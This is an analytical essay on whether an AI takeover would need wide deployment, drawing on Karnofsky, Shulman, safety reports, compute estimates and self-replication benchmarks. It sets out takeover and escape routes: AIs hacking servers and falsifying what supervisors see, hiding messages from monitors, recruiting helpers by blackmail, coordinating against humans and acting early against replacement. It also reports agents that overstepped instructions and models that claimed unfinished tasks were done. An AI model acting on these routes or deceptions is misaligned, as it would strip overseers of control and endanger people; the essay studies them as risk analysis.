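# Whether an AI takeover would need AI to be widely deployed

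## What counts as wide deployment, and where a takeover might need it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power over humanity that humans did not intend to give and cannot take back. People often assume this could happen only after AI had spread through the economy, government and the armed forces, because software with no connection to anything important seems to have no means of seizing power. If that assumption is right, people will probably have years of visible adoption in which to notice trouble, but otherwise the trouble could begin inside one company, with a system that no customer has used.

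*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosophy paper, describes the usual scenario, in which AI systems come to outperform humans in many fields. They also outnumber humans, because companies build them into phones, computers, televisions and cars, and they are part of military and economic systems. From that position they might be able to seize more power, provided they could coordinate. Holden Karnofsky described a similar scenario in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, but added that such wide deployment "isn't strictly necessary" for the situation to be dangerous.

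### Training, deployment and release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes AI development as a series of stages. In training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of data and adjust it until it performs well. The first part of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers need this hardware and its processing time, usually called "compute", both to train AI systems and to run copies of them afterwards.

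Deployment means putting a system to work on real tasks. A company may use the system only for its own work, which is internal deployment, or make it available to customers or the public, which is release. Some companies release a model by letting anybody download it, others by offering access through a website or programming interface they run. Internal deployment can come well before release, so a system may be writing code and running experiments for its developer before the public knows it exists. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about such systems.

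A system is misaligned if it pursues goals or takes actions that its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. "Get the coin" and "go to that place" had required the same behaviour during training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

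Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems act in ways that undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people adopt AI so broadly and rely on it so heavily for decisions that their control gradually weakens. The passive form requires wide deployment by definition, so the dispute is about whether the active form does too.

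Disempowerment is the lasting loss, sudden or gradual, of humanity's ability to steer its own future. This is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, where humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. He distinguishes it from domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build a decent life, such as by finding food and shelter or keeping up friendships. These can occur separately. For example, humans might live comfortably but have no say in the direction of their world.

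### Five meanings of "widely deployed"

People use "widely deployed" in at least five senses, and an AI system can be deployed widely in one sense and narrowly in the others.

Wide deployment can mean that many copies of an AI system are running. AI systems are software, so a developer with enough compute can run many copies of the same system. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the feasible number of copies of an AI able to replace a human engineer between thousands and hundreds of millions, and stresses how uncertain this is. It is also unclear how to count copies, since, as Bales points out, one might describe the same deployment as many systems or as many threads of a single system. All of the copies could run in one company's data centres. The number could also rise without a human decision if an AI system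 self-replicated, meaning that it set up working copies of itself on other machines.

Wide deployment can also mean that many sectors use AI, which is what adoption surveys usually measure. Adoption is very uneven across sectors. Reported use in the United States ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to figures cited by Bengio and colleagues. Another meaning is public access, which a company can grant to millions of people in a day by releasing a system, without giving the system any new power over machinery or money.

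Wide deployment can also mean control of physical equipment, such as cars, factory robots and military drones, or authority to act without a person's approval. In a study of loss of control for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a system with permission to run any code on a machine. The human in charge may not know what it is running, and is for practical purposes no longer involved.

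The table sets four invented cases against the five meanings.

| Case | Copies running | Sectors | Public access | Physical equipment | Authority to act without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that can fire weapons on its own judgement | One | One | None | Weapons | Complete, within its task |
| A public chatbot that only answers questions | Millions | Nearly all | Open | None | Almost none |
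| Research agents inside an AI company | Thousands | One | None | None | Broad: they write and run code |
| A system that transcribes old military files | A few | One | None | None | Almost none |

The weapons system is about as narrow as a deployment can be on the first three measures, and few people would say AI was widely used in a country because it had built one. Yet the system is clearly more dangerous than the chatbot, at least per copy. In the extreme case, Stix and colleagues hold that nobody should give an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

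Someone who believes that a takeover needs wide deployment could mean several things, some much more plausible than others. It is hard to believe that AI would have to be in use on farms and building sites, but the claim that it would need a great many copies, or some control over the physical world, is a serious one.

### Criticality, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues use different terms for an AI system's surroundings, taken from Stix and colleagues. They name three factors that affect the risk of losing control. Criticality is the importance of what the system interacts with, and it is high for an energy grid, a financial system or a cloud computing platform. Access covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, conversations with users, or links to other software. Permissions are the actions people have authorised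 it to take, such as running code, moving money, opening accounts or sending messages to other systems.

Stix and colleagues use a social media site to explain the difference between access and permissions. An AI system may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no way to reach the site, so it can't publish until somebody connects it.

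All of these factors describe how a particular AI system is deployed, not how many copies of it are running. If a company installs ten thousand more copies of a customer service chatbot, the criticality, access and permissions of each copy stay the same. If it gives one copy the ability to create new machines on a cloud platform, that copy gains opportunities for self-replication that the others lack. Stix and colleagues make the same point by comparing two military systems, one that scans and transcribes archive documents and one that helps to choose targets. They count only the targeting system as a high-stakes deployment. Their test is whether a malfunction could do severe harm, and whether the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure is likely to set off others.

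By that test, they class AI research as high-stakes, alongside critical infrastructure and the military, because they worry that AI systems that speed up AI research could set off a runaway rise in capability. Developers can give this work to a system that is deployed only internally, so a system could be in one of the riskiest positions that Stix and colleagues identify before it has any customers.

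Breadth still matters because the more places people deploy AI, the more likely it is that some of those places are critical. Failures can also spread between connected systems, which is why Stix and colleagues want deployers to check for cascades in ordinary settings too. But breadth increases the number of risky positions and isn't what makes a position risky.

### Degrees of loss of control

Most ways of losing control of an AI system fall far short of a takeover. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The researchers used that damage as a stand-in for both severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and sorted loss of control into three degrees.

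Deviation covers events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance. In one of their real examples, a coding system wiped a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control proper.

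Bounded loss of control, which describes eight of the 12 scenarios, causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically before humans take the affected systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The other four scenarios are of this kind, and all end in human extinction.

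The scheme has a weakness that Stix and colleagues partly concede. They used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is terrible but brief, or mild but impossible to stop. They also left human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain, which makes it less clear how to classify a takeover that leaves people alive. A lasting takeover seems to belong in the Strict degree even if nobody dies, because they describe the threshold for that degree as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. It would not be Bounded, because humans could not undo it.

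### Three claims, and three stages at which to check them

The claim that an AI takeover needs wide deployment can mean three things. It can mean that no attempt would start without wide deployment, or that an attempt could start but would be bound to fail. It can also mean only that wide deployment makes success more likely. This last version doesn't really assert a need, since it allows that a takeover could succeed without wide deployment.

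If AI agents inside a single company take serious action against their developer's intentions, that counts heavily against the claim that a takeover can't start before AI is in wide use. The claim that a takeover can't succeed before then is much harder to test, because no AI takeover has ever happened. The evidence has to be indirect, and comes from written scenarios, cases of small human groups taking power from large societies, and estimates of what an AI system would still lack.

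An AI system might start in one laboratory and be running all over the world by the time it had taken over. Wide deployment would then be a result of the takeover rather than a condition for it. It therefore helps to divide any case into three stages. In the start stage, an AI system gets its first freedom of action. In the growth stage, it gathers resources, such as compute, money, human helpers or more copies of itself. In the overpowering stage, humans can no longer prevail, even if they see the danger and act together. The beginning of this last stage may be hard to date. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred until the damage appears.

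The importance of each of the five meanings of wide deployment probably varies by stage. At the start, the authority of one system in one place may be all that matters. Growth depends more on how many copies can run and how many machines they can reach. By the overpowering stage, the AI would probably need some control over physical equipment, if only because humans could otherwise switch the servers off.

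An AI system does not have to acquire what humans have already handed over. Stix and colleagues account for this in their definition of a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough resources, access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control, or could get them independently. They expect societies to drift into that state because economic and strategic pressure favours giving AI more to do in sensitive places. However, their definition does not require humans to hand anything over, since it also covers a system that could get what it needed on its own.

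80,000 Hours takes a similar position. It holds that AI systems would have a better chance of mobilising the resources to disempower humans if people had already put them in crucial economic roles, and it expects most of the serious risks to arise amid rapid automation. But it also holds that advanced AI could deceive and undermine humans without any broad transformation of society. Its position therefore matches the weakest of the three claims, that deployment in crucial roles raises the danger but is not its only source. The article does not estimate how much such deployment raises the danger. "Crucial roles" also describes how critical AI's uses are more than how widespread they are, so even this argument gives little support to the idea that AI must be everywhere.

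All of this assumes misaligned goals. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for an active loss of control: AI systems must have the capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The question about wide deployment concerns only opportunity. Cold Takes explicitly asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. Bales likewise assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power. He sketches the usual argument that systems with very different goals might all pursue money and other forms of power, because these are useful for almost any goal, but he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Other experts disagree sharply, and some consider catastrophic outcomes implausible. A reader who sides with them can still ask how much deployment a takeover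 would need.

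## Karnofsky's argument that a few AIs could be enough

In an appendix to the same Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky defends his remark about wide deployment. He tells two takeover stories, one in which humans have created a huge population of AI systems and one in which they have held back and created few. He offers both as speculative examples and doesn't ask the reader to rely on their details.

In both stories the AI systems have roughly human abilities. They can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, including the work of highly paid scientists, software engineers and traders. Other writers had imagined much stronger AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligent system that could hack software across the world, design new weapons and think of plans that no human would. One such system might be enough to defeat humanity by itself. A handful of AI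 systems with ordinary human abilities could not defeat eight billion people, so Karnofsky has to explain how their numbers would grow.

### If humans create many AIs

In the first story, the company that develops human-level AI runs hundreds of millions of copies, which it uses to make money and to find ways of running still more on the same hardware. AI then spreads through the economy and perhaps the armed forces, as in the usual scenario, and companies use it for high-level decisions. The AIs are hostile throughout, but they mostly behave well because good behaviour leads humans to give them more to do. Humans catch a few of them causing trouble but keep using AI. Karnofsky compares this period to the time before a revolution, when rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail.

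By this point the AI systems are numerous and hold useful positions, but most of the servers they run on are in a few places, which humans could shut down or attack if the threat became obvious. The AI systems therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories without interference.

Karnofsky suggests several ways AI systems could get a headquarters. Human helpers could rent servers and buy land in their own names, and the authorities would find it hard to recognise a threat on what was officially human property. The AI systems could also exploit security holes in their own company's servers and falsify what the company sees, so that managers believed the systems were working on profitable projects while the server farm served as their headquarters. If AI systems already operated enough military equipment, they might defend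 a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

The headquarters then grows as the AI systems earn money and buy more computers and factories. It doesn't have to stay secret forever, because once it could do enough damage in retaliation, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AI systems could also spread across several sites, including some hardware whose owners don't know they are there. Eventually, AI systems elsewhere in the world side with the headquarters. Humans can switch off the ones they notice, but then they lose their own servers and robots at a time when they need them.

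### If humans create few

In the second story, humans move slowly and restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing hardware. Karnofsky borrows an image from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, and describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The tinder is all the compute that isn't running human-level AI, and a spark is any AI system that gets free. Whoever can rent a large amount of compute can run many AIs, and the money and research these AIs produce will make it possible to run more.

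The takeover starts with one AI system that hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. It recruits a few human helpers, earns money and rents more servers, until its helpers are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting computers for automated trading. The AI might not need helpers to rent servers, since cloud companies don't usually ask customers to turn up in person.

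Karnofsky calls this situation "in many ways even more dangerous" than the first, because a single AI could make many copies of itself with little competition for server space. This reason applies only to the growth stage. He makes the claim in parentheses in the main text, and his appendix never directly compares the two situations.

The two stories differ most in where they start. In the first, AI is already widely deployed in nearly every sense, and the AI systems lack only coordination and a safe base. In the second, one system starts with almost nothing and has to acquire copies, money, servers and helpers. Both stories end with a huge number of copies running, so in the second, wide deployment results from the takeover attempt.

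The second story also ends before any confrontation with humanity. The AI systems would presumably then set up a headquarters, but they would not have allies already at work inside armies and factories. They would have to build, buy or hack the equipment that humans hand over in the first story, and Karnofsky doesn't say how much harder that would be.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on how much hardware there is for an escaped AI to expand into. It would have plenty if humans kept building data centres but limited what ran in them, and less if they slowed down by making fewer chips. The argument therefore applies much more to the first kind of caution than to the second.

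### How many copies one company could run

Both stories rely on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Hardware that has finished training a system can therefore run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ operations, an operation being a single step of arithmetic, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The sum is then:

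10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of running time. A company could run 317 million copies for one year, or twice as many for six months if its hardware were fast enough.

Karnofsky took the framework from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the world. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, which is fairly early by the report's estimates, and that running it would take a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. He says that using all of the report's central assumptions would give even more copies, but at a later date.

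The result is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, but only about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky's main worry is a population of AIs about as large as humanity or larger, so even in his first story the AIs would have to grow in number. He expects them to do this by renting more hardware with their earnings and by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

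This calculation holds only if the company can keep using the hardware. A company that rents its computers and has spent its whole budget on training can't run anything until it finds more money. The delay would probably be short, because investors would have good reason to fund a working human-level AI.

### The sum against real hardware

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work was harder.

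A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If each AI worker used tokens at that rate, OpenAI could run about 80 million of them. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

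Epoch AI also tried a method closer to Karnofsky's, dividing the same compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ operations a second. This gave only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each worker is a tenth of that, so it would give about a million.

OpenAI can also run copies on the chips that it normally uses for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. At full speed, OpenAI's hardware could run about 34 million copies at Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations a second each. But chips that run AI models don't reach full speed. At the 5% to 30% of full speed that Epoch AI assumed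 in its digital-worker estimate, the hardware could run between 1.7 million and 10 million copies.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, covers 2027 instead. It projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to automate research, enough to run 300,000 to 600,000 copies of its AI. The copies would think at around 20 times human speed, so 300,000 of them might do the work of 6 million people. If the company used all of its compute this way, the copies might do the work of around 100 million people, although the forecast doesn't suggest that any company would do this.

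| Estimate | Hardware | Copies or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's sum, in Cold Takes | One year of the compute that trained a system of about 2036 | 317 million |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | OpenAI's compute for running models, 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | The same | 100,000 |
| Karnofsky's running cost on Epoch AI's chip count | All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.7 million to 10 million |
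| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute, 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000, at around 20 times human speed |

Company leaders use similar numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that a single cluster of chips could run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed by about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes him asking readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants. Because the 50 million figure is part of a thought experiment, it isn't much use as an independent estimate.

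Each of these numbers could be off by more than a factor of ten. Most are far below 317 million, but Karnofsky was describing a later system that takes much more compute to train. To run 317 million copies at once, the company in his scenario would need the equivalent of 16 million H100s running at full speed, about nine times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If it could keep growing at that rate, it would pass the equivalent of 16 million H100s during 2027.

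The estimates do support the more modest claim that a company that had developed human-level AI could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and perhaps many millions, before releasing it to anyone. AI would then be widely deployed only in the sense that many copies were running.

The calculation is less useful for the second story, because an escaped AI doesn't take its developer's hardware with it. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, one H100 could support between one and six copies at realistic speeds. An escaped AI would therefore need thousands of these chips to run a workforce of thousands, and tens of millions to match the workforce of a large country.

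### When few AIs would be the worse case

Karnofsky gives no numbers for his claim that a world with few AIs may be more dangerous, but a toy model with invented figures can show what the claim depends on. Suppose that humans have 10 units of labour and that a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped human control, has 2 units from its own copies. The other AIs are "lawful", meaning only that they have worked for humans so far. They supply 50 units in a world with many AIs and 1 unit in a world with few. Some fraction of them then side with the rogue.

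The rogue's share of all labour is its own 2 units plus the units that defect to it, divided by the total. If 10% of lawful AIs defect, the rogue commands 7 of 62 units in the world with many lawful AIs and 2.1 of 13 in the world with few.

| Lawful AIs that side with the rogue | Rogue's share with many AIs | Rogue's share with few AIs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 15% |
| 10% | 11% | 16% |
| One in six | 17% | 17% |
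| Half | 44% | 19% |
| All | 84% | 23% |

In this model, having few AIs is worse for humans only if fewer than one in six of the lawful AIs would defect. Without any lawful AIs, the rogue would hold 2 of the 12 units, or one sixth. Each lawful AI added moves the rogue's share towards the rate at which lawful AIs defect, so adding more of them helps humans if that rate is below one sixth and hurts them if it is above.

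The tipping point is lower for a weaker rogue. If the rogue held only 0.1 units, it would have about 1% of the labour without the lawful AIs, and a defection rate of 2% would be enough to make the world with many AIs the worse of the two. Lawful AIs therefore help humans most against a rogue that has already grown large.

A rate such as 10% may be unrealistic, because copies of one model have been through the same training. If one would side with the rogue, the others probably would too, and the result would be close to the top or bottom row of the table. Creating many AIs would then be a gamble, because the rogue's share could be about 3% or about 84%, whereas with few AIs it would stay between 15% and 23%. Anyone who thinks releasing AI gradually makes people safer has to consider the same gamble.

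The rogue never comes near a majority in the world with few AIs, so the danger there must come from growth. In the model, which leaves out growth, the rogue has 2 units in both worlds, although far more compute would be free in the world with few AIs. If the rogue instead grew to 20 units in that world and stayed at 2 in the other, its share at a 10% defection rate would be 65% with few AIs and 11% with many. About 79% of lawful AIs would then have to defect before the world with many AIs became the worse case.

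Karnofsky's claim is therefore plausible if spare compute is plentiful and most AIs would not join a revolt, but wrong if either condition fails. Nobody has tested either condition, because human-level AI in the form he describes does not exist. Labour is also a crude measure of power, because it ignores what each AI system controls.

### Whether AIs would keep each other in check

A common objection to takeover stories is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky accepts this as a good reply to many alarming stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails if AI systems share an interest in overthrowing humans and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs against humans. In the toy model, this case is the row where all the lawful AIs defect.

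Shulman made a similar argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on one AI system to police another. Shulman said that if every system would welcome a takeover, none will stop the others, and they can all act at once. He doubted that humans could keep the systems from communicating, since the systems could hide messages in web pages, scientific papers or a company's internal network.

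This is a better explanation of how AI systems could coordinate than of why they would. Systems with different goals have no obvious reason to help each other, and each might gain if humans stopped the other. Even a small difference could matter a great deal if the systems pursue their goals single-mindedly. But companies train their systems by similar methods, which could produce similar goals. Systems with different goals might also agree to divide the gains, if they trusted each other to keep the agreement.

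Shulman took disagreement among AIs seriously, but he didn't find it very reassuring. A system that expects its developer to replace it with a newer model has a reason to act early, before its chances are good. That might give humans a useful warning, or it might make the danger come sooner. He also thought the threat of mutual destruction might deter AI systems less than it deters people. Developers create and delete copies constantly during training, so the goals that persist may not include preserving any particular copy. A faction might accept enormous losses as long as some copies and enough machinery to rebuild remained. That machinery would have to be very advanced or very large, which Shulman called the main limit on the idea.

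Rivalry between AIs therefore protects humans only if some of the rivals side with humans. A world where five hostile factions hold each other back is unstable, and humans could still lose. In a world with few AIs, there may be no conspiracy, but humans also have few capable AI systems to search for intruders and repair the security holes that a rogue AI would use.

### Skill, security and human helpers

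The scenario with few AIs has four main premises: human-level skill, weak computer security, willing human helpers and spare compute. A rogue AI needs all four at roughly the same time, at least in Karnofsky's version.

A rogue AI would need a broad range of skills. One that writes excellent software but is poor at deceiving people, managing money or planning over months could fail at any of several steps. Epoch AI's large counts of digital workers can therefore mislead. They measure the work AI could do on tasks it has already mastered, but a rogue AI would have to complete a long series of tasks, including the ones it does worst.

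Karnofsky's "general impression" is that security holes are widespread and that competent people can find many of them. He links to a list of serious breaches, a collection of quotations, and a cartoon that he admits is not exactly rigorous evidence. The premise is reasonable, but he does little to prove it. It is easier to test than his other premises, because researchers can check whether an AI system can break into a machine and copy itself there.

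Shulman put the most weight on security. He told Patel that the tools humans use to monitor and correct an AI system are software running on computers. A system that can hack those computers can change what its supervisors see and what it is allowed to do. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already keep large stocks of software flaws that the makers don't know about.

In Shulman's version, the AI system doesn't have to escape. Giant server farms are few and governments know where they are, so it may do better to stay where it is and let humans supply it with chips and electricity. Shulman was describing a world with many AI systems, but the same method would work for a few copies inside one company. They wouldn't need AI to be widely deployed, because they would be using hardware their developer had already given them.

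Human helpers would do what software can't, such as signing leases, receiving deliveries and meeting officials in person. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit them through manipulation, blackmail and sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover. When Patel objected that somebody has to open the bank accounts in person, Shulman replied that an AI system could use a false identity to hire people online or pay criminals. The argument therefore requires helpers who are willing to do a job, but they don't need to know who their employer is. A rogue AI would also be limited by money. Shulman suggested that it could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, but he also said that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation's army.

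### Whether any compute would be spare

The compute premise is the easiest to check against current figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15%. At first sight, this seems to leave a lot of compute that a few AIs could use.

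However, most of it is probably in use. Smaller AI companies run their own models on it, and other firms use it to generate images, control robots, study biology or choose what people see on social media. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. An escaped AI that wanted thousands of chips would have to take them from somebody or outbid a paying customer.

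An AI system might be able to outbid the current users of the chips it needs. By Epoch AI's estimate, a debugging task that costs $50 to $100 with a software engineer could cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. An AI system that sold such work at human prices could pay several times the going rate for its chips and still make a profit. This favours Karnofsky's view of the world with few AIs, because human prices would last there. In a world with many AIs, competition would lower the price of the work and raise the price of the chips. The tinder in his image can therefore include hardware already in use, if that use earns less than human-level AI would.

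The share of hardware outside the leading companies may also shrink. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, increase theirs a third faster than the world does, and hold about 80% within five years. An escaped AI would then have a smaller share to rent from, but a rogue system inside one of the two companies would have a much larger share within reach.

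Governments may also restrict access to compute. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips, and a country that believed human-level AI was close would probably buy up hardware, guard it and monitor who else was using it. Competition between states would then put much of the available compute out of reach before human-level AI arrived. This is a good objection to the idea that anyone could rent a large amount of compute unnoticed.

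This objection is weaker against a takeover from inside. A data centre with its own power supply, built to withstand spies and missiles, would also be hard for outsiders to shut down if its AI systems turned hostile. Those systems would then have a well-defended headquarters without having to build one. An AI system could also take advantage of rivalry between countries. Shulman imagined a rogue AI offering its abilities to a country that had fallen behind in AI, in return for servers and workers. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman answered that each government would worry about another one accepting first, and Patel noted that the AI could pretend to be a human organisation.

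### Whether early signs would be enough

People might also notice the trouble early and stop it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he notes that in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. This comparison supports him less than he suggests, because many people stand to gain if the rebels win a civil war, while almost nobody would gain from an AI takeover. Humans therefore have a stronger reason to unite against a takeover, although they have often failed to unite against other shared dangers.

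Early signs also matter more in the story with few AIs. In the first story, the AI systems can behave well and wait while humans make more of them. A lone AI gains nothing by staying quiet, so it has to break into servers, earn money and recruit people while it is still weak enough for one alert administrator to stop it. Its main protection is that these activities resemble ordinary crime or business. Investigators who found a stolen account or a suspicious trading firm would have to realise that an AI system was behind it, and then find every other copy. If they missed even one, that copy could start again with the same skills, provided it could find a poorly defended server.

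## Could an escaped AI gather enough computing power?

Karnofsky's "dry tinder" argument depends on the growth stage, when an AI that had escaped onto a handful of servers would have to multiply its computing power many thousands of times while people searched for it.

### What an escaped AI would need

An escaped AI would need its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, because nobody can run a copy of a model without them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Until one of those models copied its weights elsewhere, its developer could stop it by switching off the service.

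A model that anyone can download doesn't face this barrier. Such models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to external data in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Public access, which is one meaning of wide deployment, therefore matters at the start stage even if hardly anyone uses the model.

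The AI would also need machines that could run it. Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as the H100. A machine usually has eight of them. The AI would have to pay for these machines or steal time on them, and keep its copies working when hardware failed or an account closed. The copies would also have to go undiscovered for long enough, because a copy found within a day can't contribute much to growth.

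### Tests of the component skills

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, covers most of this list. AISI worked backwards from an AI copying itself across the internet to four abilities small enough to test: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or compute, getting a copy to run on new machines, and persistence, which means keeping those machines and staying out of human control.

The tests consist of 20 families of tasks. In one, a model has to open an account with a cloud company. In another, it has to set up a copy of itself that can do the same task. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and, where possible, used simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies.

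None of the seven leading models AISI tested could do every task. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. However, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts at a task would get credit for it about half the time. An escaped AI might not get ten attempts, since a failure could alert somebody.

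The models were good at using well-defined interfaces, such as the websites of cloud companies. But they all failed a simple version of the identity check that banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would last. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, while others claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing.

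Later models did much better. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI found that the models were still best at getting money and compute, and weaker at setting up copies of themselves and keeping them running. It judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where an AI would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

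A model can look competent at every stage of a job and still usually fail to complete the whole job. For example, if an AI had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages and only one attempt at each, it would get through all four about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The 13% isn't a forecast, because the 60% in AISI's results is an average over simplified tasks.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could self-replicate, or that it would try to. A model that can do every necessary part might still be unable to combine them. The tests are more informative when a model fails, because a model that can't do one of the parts probably can't self-replicate. AISI had seen no model attempt self-replication spontaneously, but it wrote this before the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents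 attacked another company's systems.

### Results from 2026

Newer tests combine hacking with self-replication. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate in tests by Palisade Research, a security research group, rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The researchers had chosen weakly defended machines as the targets.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert who wasn't involved in the research, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought even a medium level of monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy of a large model would be very conspicuous.

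Small models have less of this problem. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (also called weights) could already do many of the separate steps of self-replication, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the tests were simplified partly by removing some security steps.

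Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. An AI that spread across household devices would be hard to stop, because there would be no central place to switch it off. It might also spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. Anthropic has said that no such AI is loose yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

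These results make it more plausible that some AI could survive outside human control, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could become powerful. If the copies doubled every three days, one device would become a million in about two months, but these would be slow devices running a weak model. Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems that can do the work of skilled professionals, and such models are far too big to run on a device like an oven. They need accelerators, which are expensive and whose owners have good reason to look for unauthorized use.

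The gap between small and large models may shrink. The forecast for the end of 2026 assumes that small models will soon do what only larger ones can do now. But larger models will presumably have improved by then too, and defenders will be able to use them.

### The 2024 exchange

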